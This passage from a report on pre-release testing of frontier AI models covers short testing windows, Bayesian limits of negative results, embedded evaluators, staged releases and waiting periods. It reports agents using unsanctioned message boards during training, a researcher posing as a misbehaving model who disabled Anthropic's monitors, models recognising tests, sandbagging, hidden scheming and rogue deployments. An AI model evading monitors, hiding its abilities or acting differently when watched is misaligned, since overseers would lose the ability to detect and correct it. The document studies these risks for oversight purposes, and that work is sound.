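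METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed these incidents, because this suggested the company would also notice worse ones. METR warned that if a later model misbehaved less often, it might simply have learned to avoid detection. Testers can't check for this in a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, the month before METR published its assessment. An outside tester could have learned of this only if OpenAI had noticed and reported it.

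METR had more access for a separate study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. For the study, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which are roughly equivalent to a model's visible reasoning. A week of testing through an API could not have revealed these weaknesses in the monitoring.

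Developers can study some of these situations without giving an untested model access to live systems. Williams and colleagues extended their simulation to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model imitated the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code from the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. When that model had all this information, a GPT-5.4 judge could not reliably tell simulated sessions from real ones, and picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time. Without the information, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

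The simulation starts from work an earlier model was already doing, so it may not reveal what a new model would do with abilities or tools its predecessor lacked. Single-agent sessions would probably not have reproduced the group that formed in July either.

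## Whether results obtained under deadline are evidence of safety

A short testing window weakens evidence that a model is safe much more than evidence that it is dangerous. If a model breaks into a well-defended network on the second day of testing, the tester knows it can, and more days won't change that, provided the tester has ruled out cheating and faults in the setup. The tester learns much less from two days of failed attempts, because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold, a larger token budget or one more attempt.

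### How far a negative result lowers the risk

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model is above the capability threshold. As before, s is the test's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. After a negative result, the chance that the model is above the threshold is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The probability that a model is dangerous despite passing a test is the chance that it is dangerous and the test misses it, divided by that same chance plus the chance that it is harmless and the test correctly clears it. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, then at a sensitivity of 0.5 a model that passes has a 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.81), or 5.8%, chance of being dangerous. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%.

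| Chance of danger before the test | After a negative result, s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 19% | 4.5% |

*The false positive rate is 10% throughout.*

If a test's sensitivity is as low as its false positive rate, a negative result is not evidence of safety, because dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to produce it. Sensitivity can fall even lower if dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do. If the test flags 5% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a negative result raises the chance of danger from 10% to 10.5%.

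Positive results need some care too. If a proxy test has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%, a high score raises the chance of danger from 10% to only 36%. A break-in that the tester has watched and checked is much stronger evidence, because its false positive rate is close to zero.

### Measuring what a short test would miss

Testers rarely know how likely a test run under deadline was to detect a dangerous capability. METR had checked its monitors for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max against known examples of cheating and sandbagging. This measured how well the monitors detected such behaviour in transcripts, but not how likely METR's tasks were to expose a model capable of rogue replication.

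One way to measure sensitivity is to plant abilities. A developer could train some models to exploit a particular kind of software flaw only when the prompt contains a password, mix them with ordinary models, and give them all to a team that has the usual number of days and doesn't know which is which. The team's sensitivity is the share of planted abilities it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary models it flags.

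The exercise needs many models. If the team finds 16 of 20 planted abilities, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 94%. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 90%, the team would have to find 29 out of 29. Planted abilities may also be unrepresentative, because a password hides an ability almost completely, while a natural ability often produces near misses that an alert tester can follow up.

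Another way to estimate how much a short test misses is to repeat it with more time. One team tests a set of older models for a week, and another tests the same models for three months. If the long test finds ten abilities above the threshold and the short one found six of them, the short test's sensitivity is about 60%. That figure is probably too high, because the long test can miss abilities as well. The long test also has to include models that the short test cleared, because a developer that follows up only on warnings will never count the short test's misses.

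Two short tests can give a rough estimate of a short test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous capabilities it detects, without a long test for comparison. If team B finds six dangerous capabilities and team A, working separately, found four of them, A's sensitivity is about 67%. Shared blind spots make this estimate too high. The estimate also goes out of date because newer models gain more from large token budgets, so the same short test may miss more of their capabilities.

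### Cases where later evidence confirmed or weakened a result

UK AISI spent three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, looking mainly for attempts to sabotage AI safety research, and found none. Its findings largely agreed with Anthropic's own analysis, and it later told Anthropic that they appeared to hold for the final model too.

Some of those findings are reliable because they concern common behaviour. Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5, and three days is long enough to measure a difference that large. The finding of no sabotage is less certain. UK AISI warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not being caught. A later test with the same design could miss the same behaviour, so getting the same result again would add little evidence of safety.

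Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not attack fully hardened targets. This may have been correct for the targets Irregular used, but UK AISI's Zero Energy test showed that it was not a general limit on the model.

Later evidence weakened the reasoning behind METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had been reassured in June that OpenAI noticed its models' misbehaviour, but agents were already using the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI disclosed later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If that is right, more days of testing at the end would not have helped.

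Nobody can calculate a sensitivity from cases like these, because there are few of them and a result that later proves wrong attracts more attention than one that holds up.

### Discounting a clean result

Many people who work on evaluations treat a clean result from a short test as weak evidence. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim calls both trusting evaluations and ignoring them obvious mistakes. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, warns that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack the time and model access that rigorous testing needs. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), who write about AI and law, go further and argue that short-term testing reveals little about how a system performs in the real world.

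This view fits Bayes' rule well, but it doesn't specify how much to discount a result. If a developer assumes a test sensitivity of 0.9 and a critic assumes 0.5, their estimates of the chance that the model has the dangerous capability can differ almost fivefold after the same negative result.

The disagreement about the test's sensitivity doesn't always affect the decision. Suppose precautions are justified whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If the chance was 10% before the test, the developer and the critic would both put it below 10% afterwards. If it was 30%, the developer's estimate falls to 4.5% but the critic's only to 19%, so the decision depends on a sensitivity that nobody has measured. The sensible course is to calculate the chance of danger using the lowest plausible sensitivity, and keep the precautions if it is still above 10%.

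### Demanding an argument that the test would have worked

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set a stricter condition. They want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it failed a test. For an existing model there are three:

- The testers considered every relevant threat.
- A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one.
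- The testers brought out the model's full ability.

Without good reasons for these, Barnett and Thiergart argue, nobody should draw conclusions that go beyond the specific tests.

Barnett and Thiergart think there may be good reasons to treat a failure to find dangerous capabilities as evidence of safety from misuse, because testers can have advantages that attackers lack. A tester might fine-tune a model that has no safety training, while the public can reach only a monitored version through an API. This access can partly make up for a short window, since a week with the unprotected model may reveal more than months of attempts against the filters. The advantage disappears if the developer releases the weights. For models that act on their own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions needed to infer safety from test results. Such a model might find a route to harm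 that no human had considered, or deliberately underperform.

Apollo Research received one early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and the model was released on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Developing them would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to a summary Apollo helped write for the system card, its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

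In Bayesian terms, Apollo judged that an aligned model and a misaligned one would have produced similar results. Apollo was testing alignment, not dangerous capabilities, so the case doesn't show that a week is too short for a capability test. Apollo needed time to build better tests, and spending extra days rerunning the ones it had wouldn't have helped.

UK AISI published its results despite similar reasons for doubt. In its tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% each for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Yet when UK AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic also found that the model was often aware of being tested without saying so. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that is both deceptive and able to recognise tests could appear harmless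 in an evaluation and behave differently once deployed.

A critic could object that the strict standard discards information. Any test that flags dangerous models more often than harmless ones lowers the risk a little, and UK AISI's readers learned about refusals and evaluation awareness that they would have missed if it had published nothing. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They think developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, and they object only to using the results to argue that a model is safe.

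The argument for treating rushed results as evidence of safety is convincing for misuse tests on a helpful-only model, where testers have good reason to think that stronger models score higher. It fails for a model that may be hiding its behaviour, because nobody knows whether the test flags dangerous models more often than safe ones. Apollo's caution was therefore justified for alignment testing but would be excessive for a routine test of biology knowledge.

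### Making the result part of a wider case

METR based its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on trends, other benchmarks and developer assurances as well as the new test scores. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 has a similar structure. It begins with what one would expect from earlier models and the training incentives, adds the alignment assessment, then argues that the model could not have undermined that assessment.

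Other evidence of safety can compensate for a weak test. If the trend across earlier models lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 3% before testing starts, a negative result from a test with a sensitivity of only 0.5 lowers it further, to 1.7%. Without the trend, the test would need a sensitivity of about 0.86 to reach the same figure. As METR points out, sandbagging by the new model also can't affect evidence from earlier models.

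Developer assurances work differently, because the test's sensitivity depends on whether they are true. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 if the assurances are true, but only 0.1 if they are false, perhaps because training taught the model to hide its reasoning. A 10% chance that they are false lowers the average sensitivity to 0.82. The remaining risk after a negative result is then 2.2% instead of 1.2%.

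The parts of the case can also fail together. An algorithmic breakthrough could both break the trend and produce a model poorly suited to the tester's old scaffold. The tester would then start out underestimating the danger and overestimating the test's sensitivity. Someone who multiplies the separate probabilities as if they were independent will be overconfident.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests one way to strengthen such cases, which is for evaluators to organise their work around the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Claims tested this way are stronger evidence than answers to a questionnaire.

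METR wrote that its evaluation of Codex-Max "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on METR to provide, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. A longer testing window would not have removed that right. A reader can find METR's reasoning about the model persuasive and still accept that METR might not have been free to publish a different conclusion. METR nevertheless considered the pilot an excellent step forward.

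Better access also doesn't settle whether test results are evidence of safety. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Brookings published it in September, after leading developers had promised outside evaluators access to their operations.

### When a clean result does harm

Some critics think evaluations can leave people worse informed than no evaluation would. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in a law journal, point out that the companies that build and sell AI also help to design and promote the tests, so the same evaluation can serve as marketing, a governance tool, and evidence for or against regulation. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* summarises an argument by Gabriel Alfour, one of the group's founders, that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. Alfour thinks that no meaningful regulation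 yet requires this and that evaluators depend too heavily on the companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms.

Some evidence suggests that warnings from evaluations have little visible effect. Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They judged 179 to be significant risks, and for 154 of those (86%) they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. If companies advertise clean results and rarely act on bad ones, outside testing will mostly provide reassurance.

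The study can't show how often companies fixed problems without announcing it, so 86% is an upper limit on how often they took no suitable action. In some cases, companies clearly did act. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in response to SecureBio's first findings.

A clean result does harm when someone reads too much into it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous and the test has a sensitivity of 0.5. A negative result leaves a 19% chance of danger, so a developer who takes precautions above 10% should keep them. If the developer drops them because it treats the result as proof of safety, not testing would have been better. Clearer reports would reduce this risk, but a developer with a launch date has a strong motive to misread even a clear one.

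Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, argues that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume the ability or admit that it needed better tests. When Opus 4.6 saturated the tests, Anthropic relied on judgment instead. Its defence is that the threshold, full automation of an entry-level researcher's job, demands reliable work over long periods, which short tasks don't measure. That is a fair account of what a rule-out test can show, but Anthropic had still lost its clearest evidence that the model was below the threshold.

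The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that Anthropic treated Apollo's missing assessment as a non-event when it should have caused alarm. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the system card, which gives Apollo's explanation under its own heading and calls the work inconclusive. But Anthropic released the model without the assessment, which suggests that it had not made release conditional on it.

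### What a report has to state

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) sets out three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. UK AISI's tests support its claim that it found no research sabotage by Opus 4.6 in its own set of tasks, but they would not support a claim that the model never sabotages research.

Many reports leave out details that a reader needs to answer the third question. METR's report on Codex-Max includes most of them, while UK AISI's statement on Opus 4.6, which takes up little more than a page of the system card, includes fewer.

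| What the reader needs | METR on Codex-Max | UK AISI on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Dated log of access, notices and draft | 3 working days |
| Checkpoint | Two checkpoints, with a possible bug in the second | Early snapshot; findings later judged to fit the final model |
| Access | Visible reasoning, but without zero data retention | Pre-release snapshot; no further detail |
| Elicitation effort | Token budget, scaffolds tried, and broken tasks | Not stated |
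| Tests dropped or unfinished | Lab sabotage omitted; scaffold comparison incomplete | Few sabotage scenarios, and no other routes to harm |
| Chance of missing the danger | Measured for the monitors only | Described in words, with no figure |
| Who could edit the text | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it | Not stated |

The number of testing days should include only the time when the tester could work on the version in question. A report should also say whether each score comes from the released model. Anthropic used the highest score any snapshot reached in its capability assessment of Opus 4.6. This rule is cautious because different snapshots did better in different domains, but a reader who doesn't know about it may think every score came from the released model.

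A developer's right to edit a report weakens the report as evidence, even if the developer never uses that right. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 10%. If there is a 30% chance that the developer would remove a worrying finding before publication, the published report has an effective sensitivity of 0.63 and a false positive rate of 7%. After a clean report, the chance of danger is 4.2% for a reader, but 1.2% for a tester who saw that the original results were clean. The 30% is invented, and METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but readers usually cannot check whether a developer's review changed a report.

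More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, access and the terms of the evaluation. It also calls for companies to let evaluators publish disagreements with one another and with company staff.

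*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

Testers should also report inconclusive work. If two groups find nothing and a third gives up because the model recognises its tests, the public should hear from all three. Apollo reported such a result in its short statement on Opus 4.6. Otherwise, readers would have seen UK AISI's clean result without knowing that another group doubted whether such tests could work.

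A useful summary might read: "In six days with the final checkpoint, we found no capability above the threshold. If the model had one, we think we had a 50% to 80% chance of finding it. We did not finish testing the long network attacks." Even a rough range is better than none, because readers can use it to calculate how strongly the result supports safety, and later testing can show whether the testers were too confident.

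### Choosing the default for an unfinished test

If a developer waits until launch day to decide what to do about an unfinished test, the people deciding will know how much a delay would cost and which result would be convenient. A rule written before testing starts avoids this.

One default is to release the model unless testers have shown it to be dangerous. This keeps useful products on schedule and doesn't punish a developer for a tester's delays. But it also rewards the developer for a short window, because testers with less time can show less danger, which makes release more likely.

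*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can lead governments to neglect some risks systematically. Industries used such demands to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. The argument concerns governments, but it also applies to a single release because the developer controls most of the access that testers need to gather evidence.

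The opposite default is to hold the model until someone has shown it to be safe. Barnett and Thiergart support a regulatory rule of this kind, which would halt development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. Under such a rule, delay costs the developer money, so it has a reason to give testers early access and a helpful-only model.

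Holding a model back has serious drawbacks as well. Users lose its benefits, including security teams who might use it to find and fix flaws. A less careful competitor may release first. Testers come under heavy pressure, since their verdict now sets the launch date. Holding a model back from the public also doesn't restrict its use inside the company. And if developers must fully justify their assumptions before release, the hold may never end. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that developers cannot currently justify many of them.

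Suppose 40 models reach their launch dates with an unfinished test, and four of them are above the danger threshold. Holding them all until the tests are finished would prevent the release of four dangerous models, if the tests catch all four, but would also delay 36 harmless ones. Holding all 40 does less harm overall if releasing one dangerous model does more than ten times as much harm as holding one model. This condition is easy to meet for mass-casualty threats when the delay is three weeks. It is harder to meet when the delay is indefinite, or for threats that the developer can quickly reverse.

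A third default is to release the model but treat it as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic committed to a version of this when it released Opus 4.5, promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was more capable, to the standard required above its AI research threshold. This meant it would not have to rely on difficult, subjective judgments about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic prepared the report for Opus 4.6 but planned to publish it shortly after the launch. The other safeguard required above the threshold, a higher level of security, was already in place.

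This default is less disruptive than a hold, but it works only if the safeguards are ready and effective. Anthropic relied on its judgment that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the higher threshold in biology, though it called that conclusion "less clear" than it would like. A developer can choose a different default for each domain. It could hold the release where a mistake could be irreversible and kill many people, and add safeguards or release as usual elsewhere.

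The rule also has to define "unfinished", or a developer can declare any test complete. A test might count as finished only if the testers had the final checkpoint for ten business days, completed every planned run of the hardest tasks, and saw no rise in the score after their last two fixes to the scaffold. If any condition is unmet on launch day, the default applies automatically, and anyone who wants an exception has to give the reasons in writing.

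## What to do about the tests that did not fit

Even when there is a default for what happens to a release if a test is unfinished, somebody still has to run the test. They can run it earlier, during the model's training, or later, after a limited release. A developer or a government can also make the testing window longer.

### Testing during training

A tester who gets a checkpoint two months before launch has time for work that doesn't fit in a one-week window, such as adapting a scaffold or recruiting specialists for an uplift trial. The results come from an unfinished model, so the tester still has to repeat a few tests on the final checkpoint, but the slowest work is done by then.

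Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the training run itself. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. A scheming model can pass tests of the final checkpoint only if it chooses well when to misbehave and testers can't follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may still misbehave clumsily or reason openly about its aims.

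Further training can remove the visible signs. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning, the effect is hard to distinguish from teaching the model to hide what it thinks. Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain. As of July 2026, it had not yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild.

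| Level of access | What outsiders examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Unfinished versions of the model, including their raw reasoning | Competitors could train on the reasoning if enough of it leaked |
| Data inspections | Training examples, practice tasks and the model's attempts at them | Evaluators learn how the developer trains its models |
| Process reviews | The developer's record of problems during training and its responses | Nobody knows how much correction is too much |

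In the simplest version, the tester sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. Apollo thinks developers should start doing this right away. But the tester can't follow up on surprising answers and has to trust that the developer ran the tests as agreed. For data inspections, Apollo suggests practising on an old training run, or sharing only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

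These assessments run alongside training, so they need not delay a release, but they do put trade secrets at risk. A developer can protect data that is valuable only in bulk by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. But an evaluator can remember a design detail that fits into one sentence, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect it.

### Evaluators inside the company

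Some risks do not show up in a checkpoint, however early the tester gets it. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 against relying on final-checkpoint tests, citing harm during internal use (such as a misaligned model corrupting its successor), risks that depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and evaluation awareness.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. METR did the first embedded assessment in March 2026, on Anthropic's monitors. It did the second with Redwood Research, investigating at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluators could not query the model involved or get infrastructure data directly.

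Companies then promised much more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which the model is trained by rewarding successful attempts. METR has also tentatively agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again.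 Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI describes this first phase as focused on alignment and safeguards. The phase could reveal a model that underperforms on purpose, which would help readers judge other test results. But it does not replace a biology or cyber test that did not fit in the testing window.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its part of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary industry commitments, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

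The criticism of the access is fair. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, plus anything else they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. OpenAI and the evaluator instead agree on the scope beforehand, so an evaluator who becomes suspicious of a system outside that scope may have no right to examine it. A narrow scope is easier to defend for a four-month pilot than for a permanent arrangement.

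The publication terms are stronger. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

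Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants a law that would require them at every frontier developer. Charnock and colleagues describe Anthropic's commitment as ongoing, while Apollo's work at OpenAI has a fixed end. How much embedded evaluators add will depend on which systems they can see and what they can publish.

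Embedded evaluators take up staff time and see more secrets than remote testers do, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, limiting what they take offsite, and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, and serious unresolved concerns to go to the company's board. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

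### Releasing in stages

If the missing tests concern the finished model, the developer can release it to a small group first and continue testing before opening it to everyone. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released it generally 13 days later, on 9 July, which is longer than many of the testing windows on record. But such a gap counts as part of the testing window only if a bad result can still delay or restrict the wider release.

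A developer can also stage a release by capability. OpenAI planned to reserve GPT-5.6's most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for trusted defenders even after the general release. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because the new safeguards could also block legitimate work, OpenAI let users retry a prompt on a less capable model and planned to reduce the disruption over time.

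Testing continued after the launch. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and said it would keep running automated attacks while the model was in use. It also promised to reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix the weakness and test again. On 3 August, 25 days after the general release, it updated the system card to describe tests with GPT-Red, a model trained to invent attacks.

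AISI recommends further tests when a developer adds tools such as web search, lets the model read longer inputs, or allows users to fine-tune it. Advances by other groups can also justify a new test, because they may help users get more out of the same model.

Real use also shows whether the developer's forecasts were right. OpenAI used simulated conversations to predict that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment rules. It had made similar forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not fairly check them, because it had changed its simulation method too much since then. A developer that wants to check its forecasts after launch has to keep the old method running long enough to make the comparison.

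Testing after release is a poor choice when a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. Even a developer that can withdraw the model can't recall instructions a user has saved or data an intruder has copied. If the model has helped to build its successor, switching it off does not remove its work from the new model. A test can wait until after release if the harm would build up slowly enough for the developer to notice and stop it. Tests for mass-casualty weapons should come before release, as should any dangerous capability test of an open-weight model.

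### A fixed wait for testing

A longer testing window would let testers finish more tests before anyone relies on the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait that starts when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights that changes if the weights change, so the auditor could later check that the model in use is the one that went through the wait.

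During the wait, the company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, long tasks or memory, are hard to find quickly. Ten calendar days contain only six to eight business days, so the initial wait would fall well short of the 20-business-day standard.

The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model that was already causing damage.

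Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next checkpoint's training too, but rejected this because developers would then offer fewer checkpoints for testing. Research ideas would also accumulate while training was on hold, which could cause a larger jump in capability when it resumed.

Because training continues, a developer could have several checkpoints waiting at once. If it filed one a week under a 10-day wait, the newest checkpoint it could use would always be between 10 and 17 days old. Under a 90-day wait, about 13 checkpoints would be waiting. No outside team could test all of them thoroughly, so testers might examine one a month in depth and check the others for signs of drift.

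The filed checkpoint can't change during the wait, but after 90 days the developer may want to release a newer version, which needs its own wait. A hash also does not cover filters, hidden instructions or scaffolds, so it would not have distinguished SecureBio's variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer should file a description of the safeguards as well, and testers should repeat the relevant tests if the safeguards change.

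### A wait meant to slow AI research

Amodei proposes a wait for a different purpose. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. His November essay proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

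Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

Amodei's wait restricts one use of a model and does not require testing. A developer could comply with it and still release the model to the public on the third day, after giving outsiders two days to test it. Amodei's legislative proposals include mandatory testing as a separate requirement. By contrast, annawang's wait blocks all ordinary internal use, because its purpose is to get the tests done first.

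*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much Amodei's wait would slow progress towards superintelligence, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

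Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the AI Futures Project's own modelling.

| Measure | Estimate by | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
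| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to pre-training | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is high. His figures for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so the real delay could be shorter.

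These delays will disappoint anyone who wants to slow AI development. Amodei hopes pacing could buy a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait grossly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude followed, as he supposes, their waits would total only 84 days.

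If the same estimates are roughly right, developers could give testers 60 days with each new model before using it in AI research, and this would delay superintelligence by only about four months. In addition to this delay, annawang's wait would stop staff from using a new model for other work, and the developer would lose sales if it also held back the public release.

Other rules could slow research without giving testers more days. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waits with a limit on the share of computing power that a company can spend on improving capabilities. They think this limit is about as good as a wait or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The limit would take effect immediately, but it would not guarantee testers any time with a particular model.

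Some people want the public to have the model during the wait. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a model should be public for at least 90 days before its developer uses it to build a successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, would bar companies from using unreleased models for internal research, partly because secret models make it harder for outsiders to see how far AI has advanced. Public use might reveal problems that testers missed, but it can't replace tests for irreversible harm, which have to finish before the model is released.

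### Competitors and idle days

A developer that waits alone risks falling behind. Reuters sees the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. A law could impose the same wait on every developer in a country, but not on foreign rivals. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and, because that is far longer than the US lead over China, probably an international agreement. Waiting a few weeks for testing is much easier to adopt, though a company close behind its rival may still resist it.

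Extra days also help little without enough testers. Suppose five developers each file one checkpoint a month, and a thorough biology test takes one team ten business days. Testing all five takes 50 team-days, and a month has about 21 business days, so three teams are needed. A single team could test only two of the checkpoints, and the other three would remain untested throughout their wait. A longer wait would let the team start more of them in time, but the backlog would still grow every month.

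Developers and governments would therefore have to fund testing teams before lengthening the wait. They could also spread out the filing dates and let testers prepare tasks in advance. annawang's wait ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not anyone has finished a test. It would work better with a short list of tests that must be complete before the developer can use the model.

### Whether the law sets a minimum

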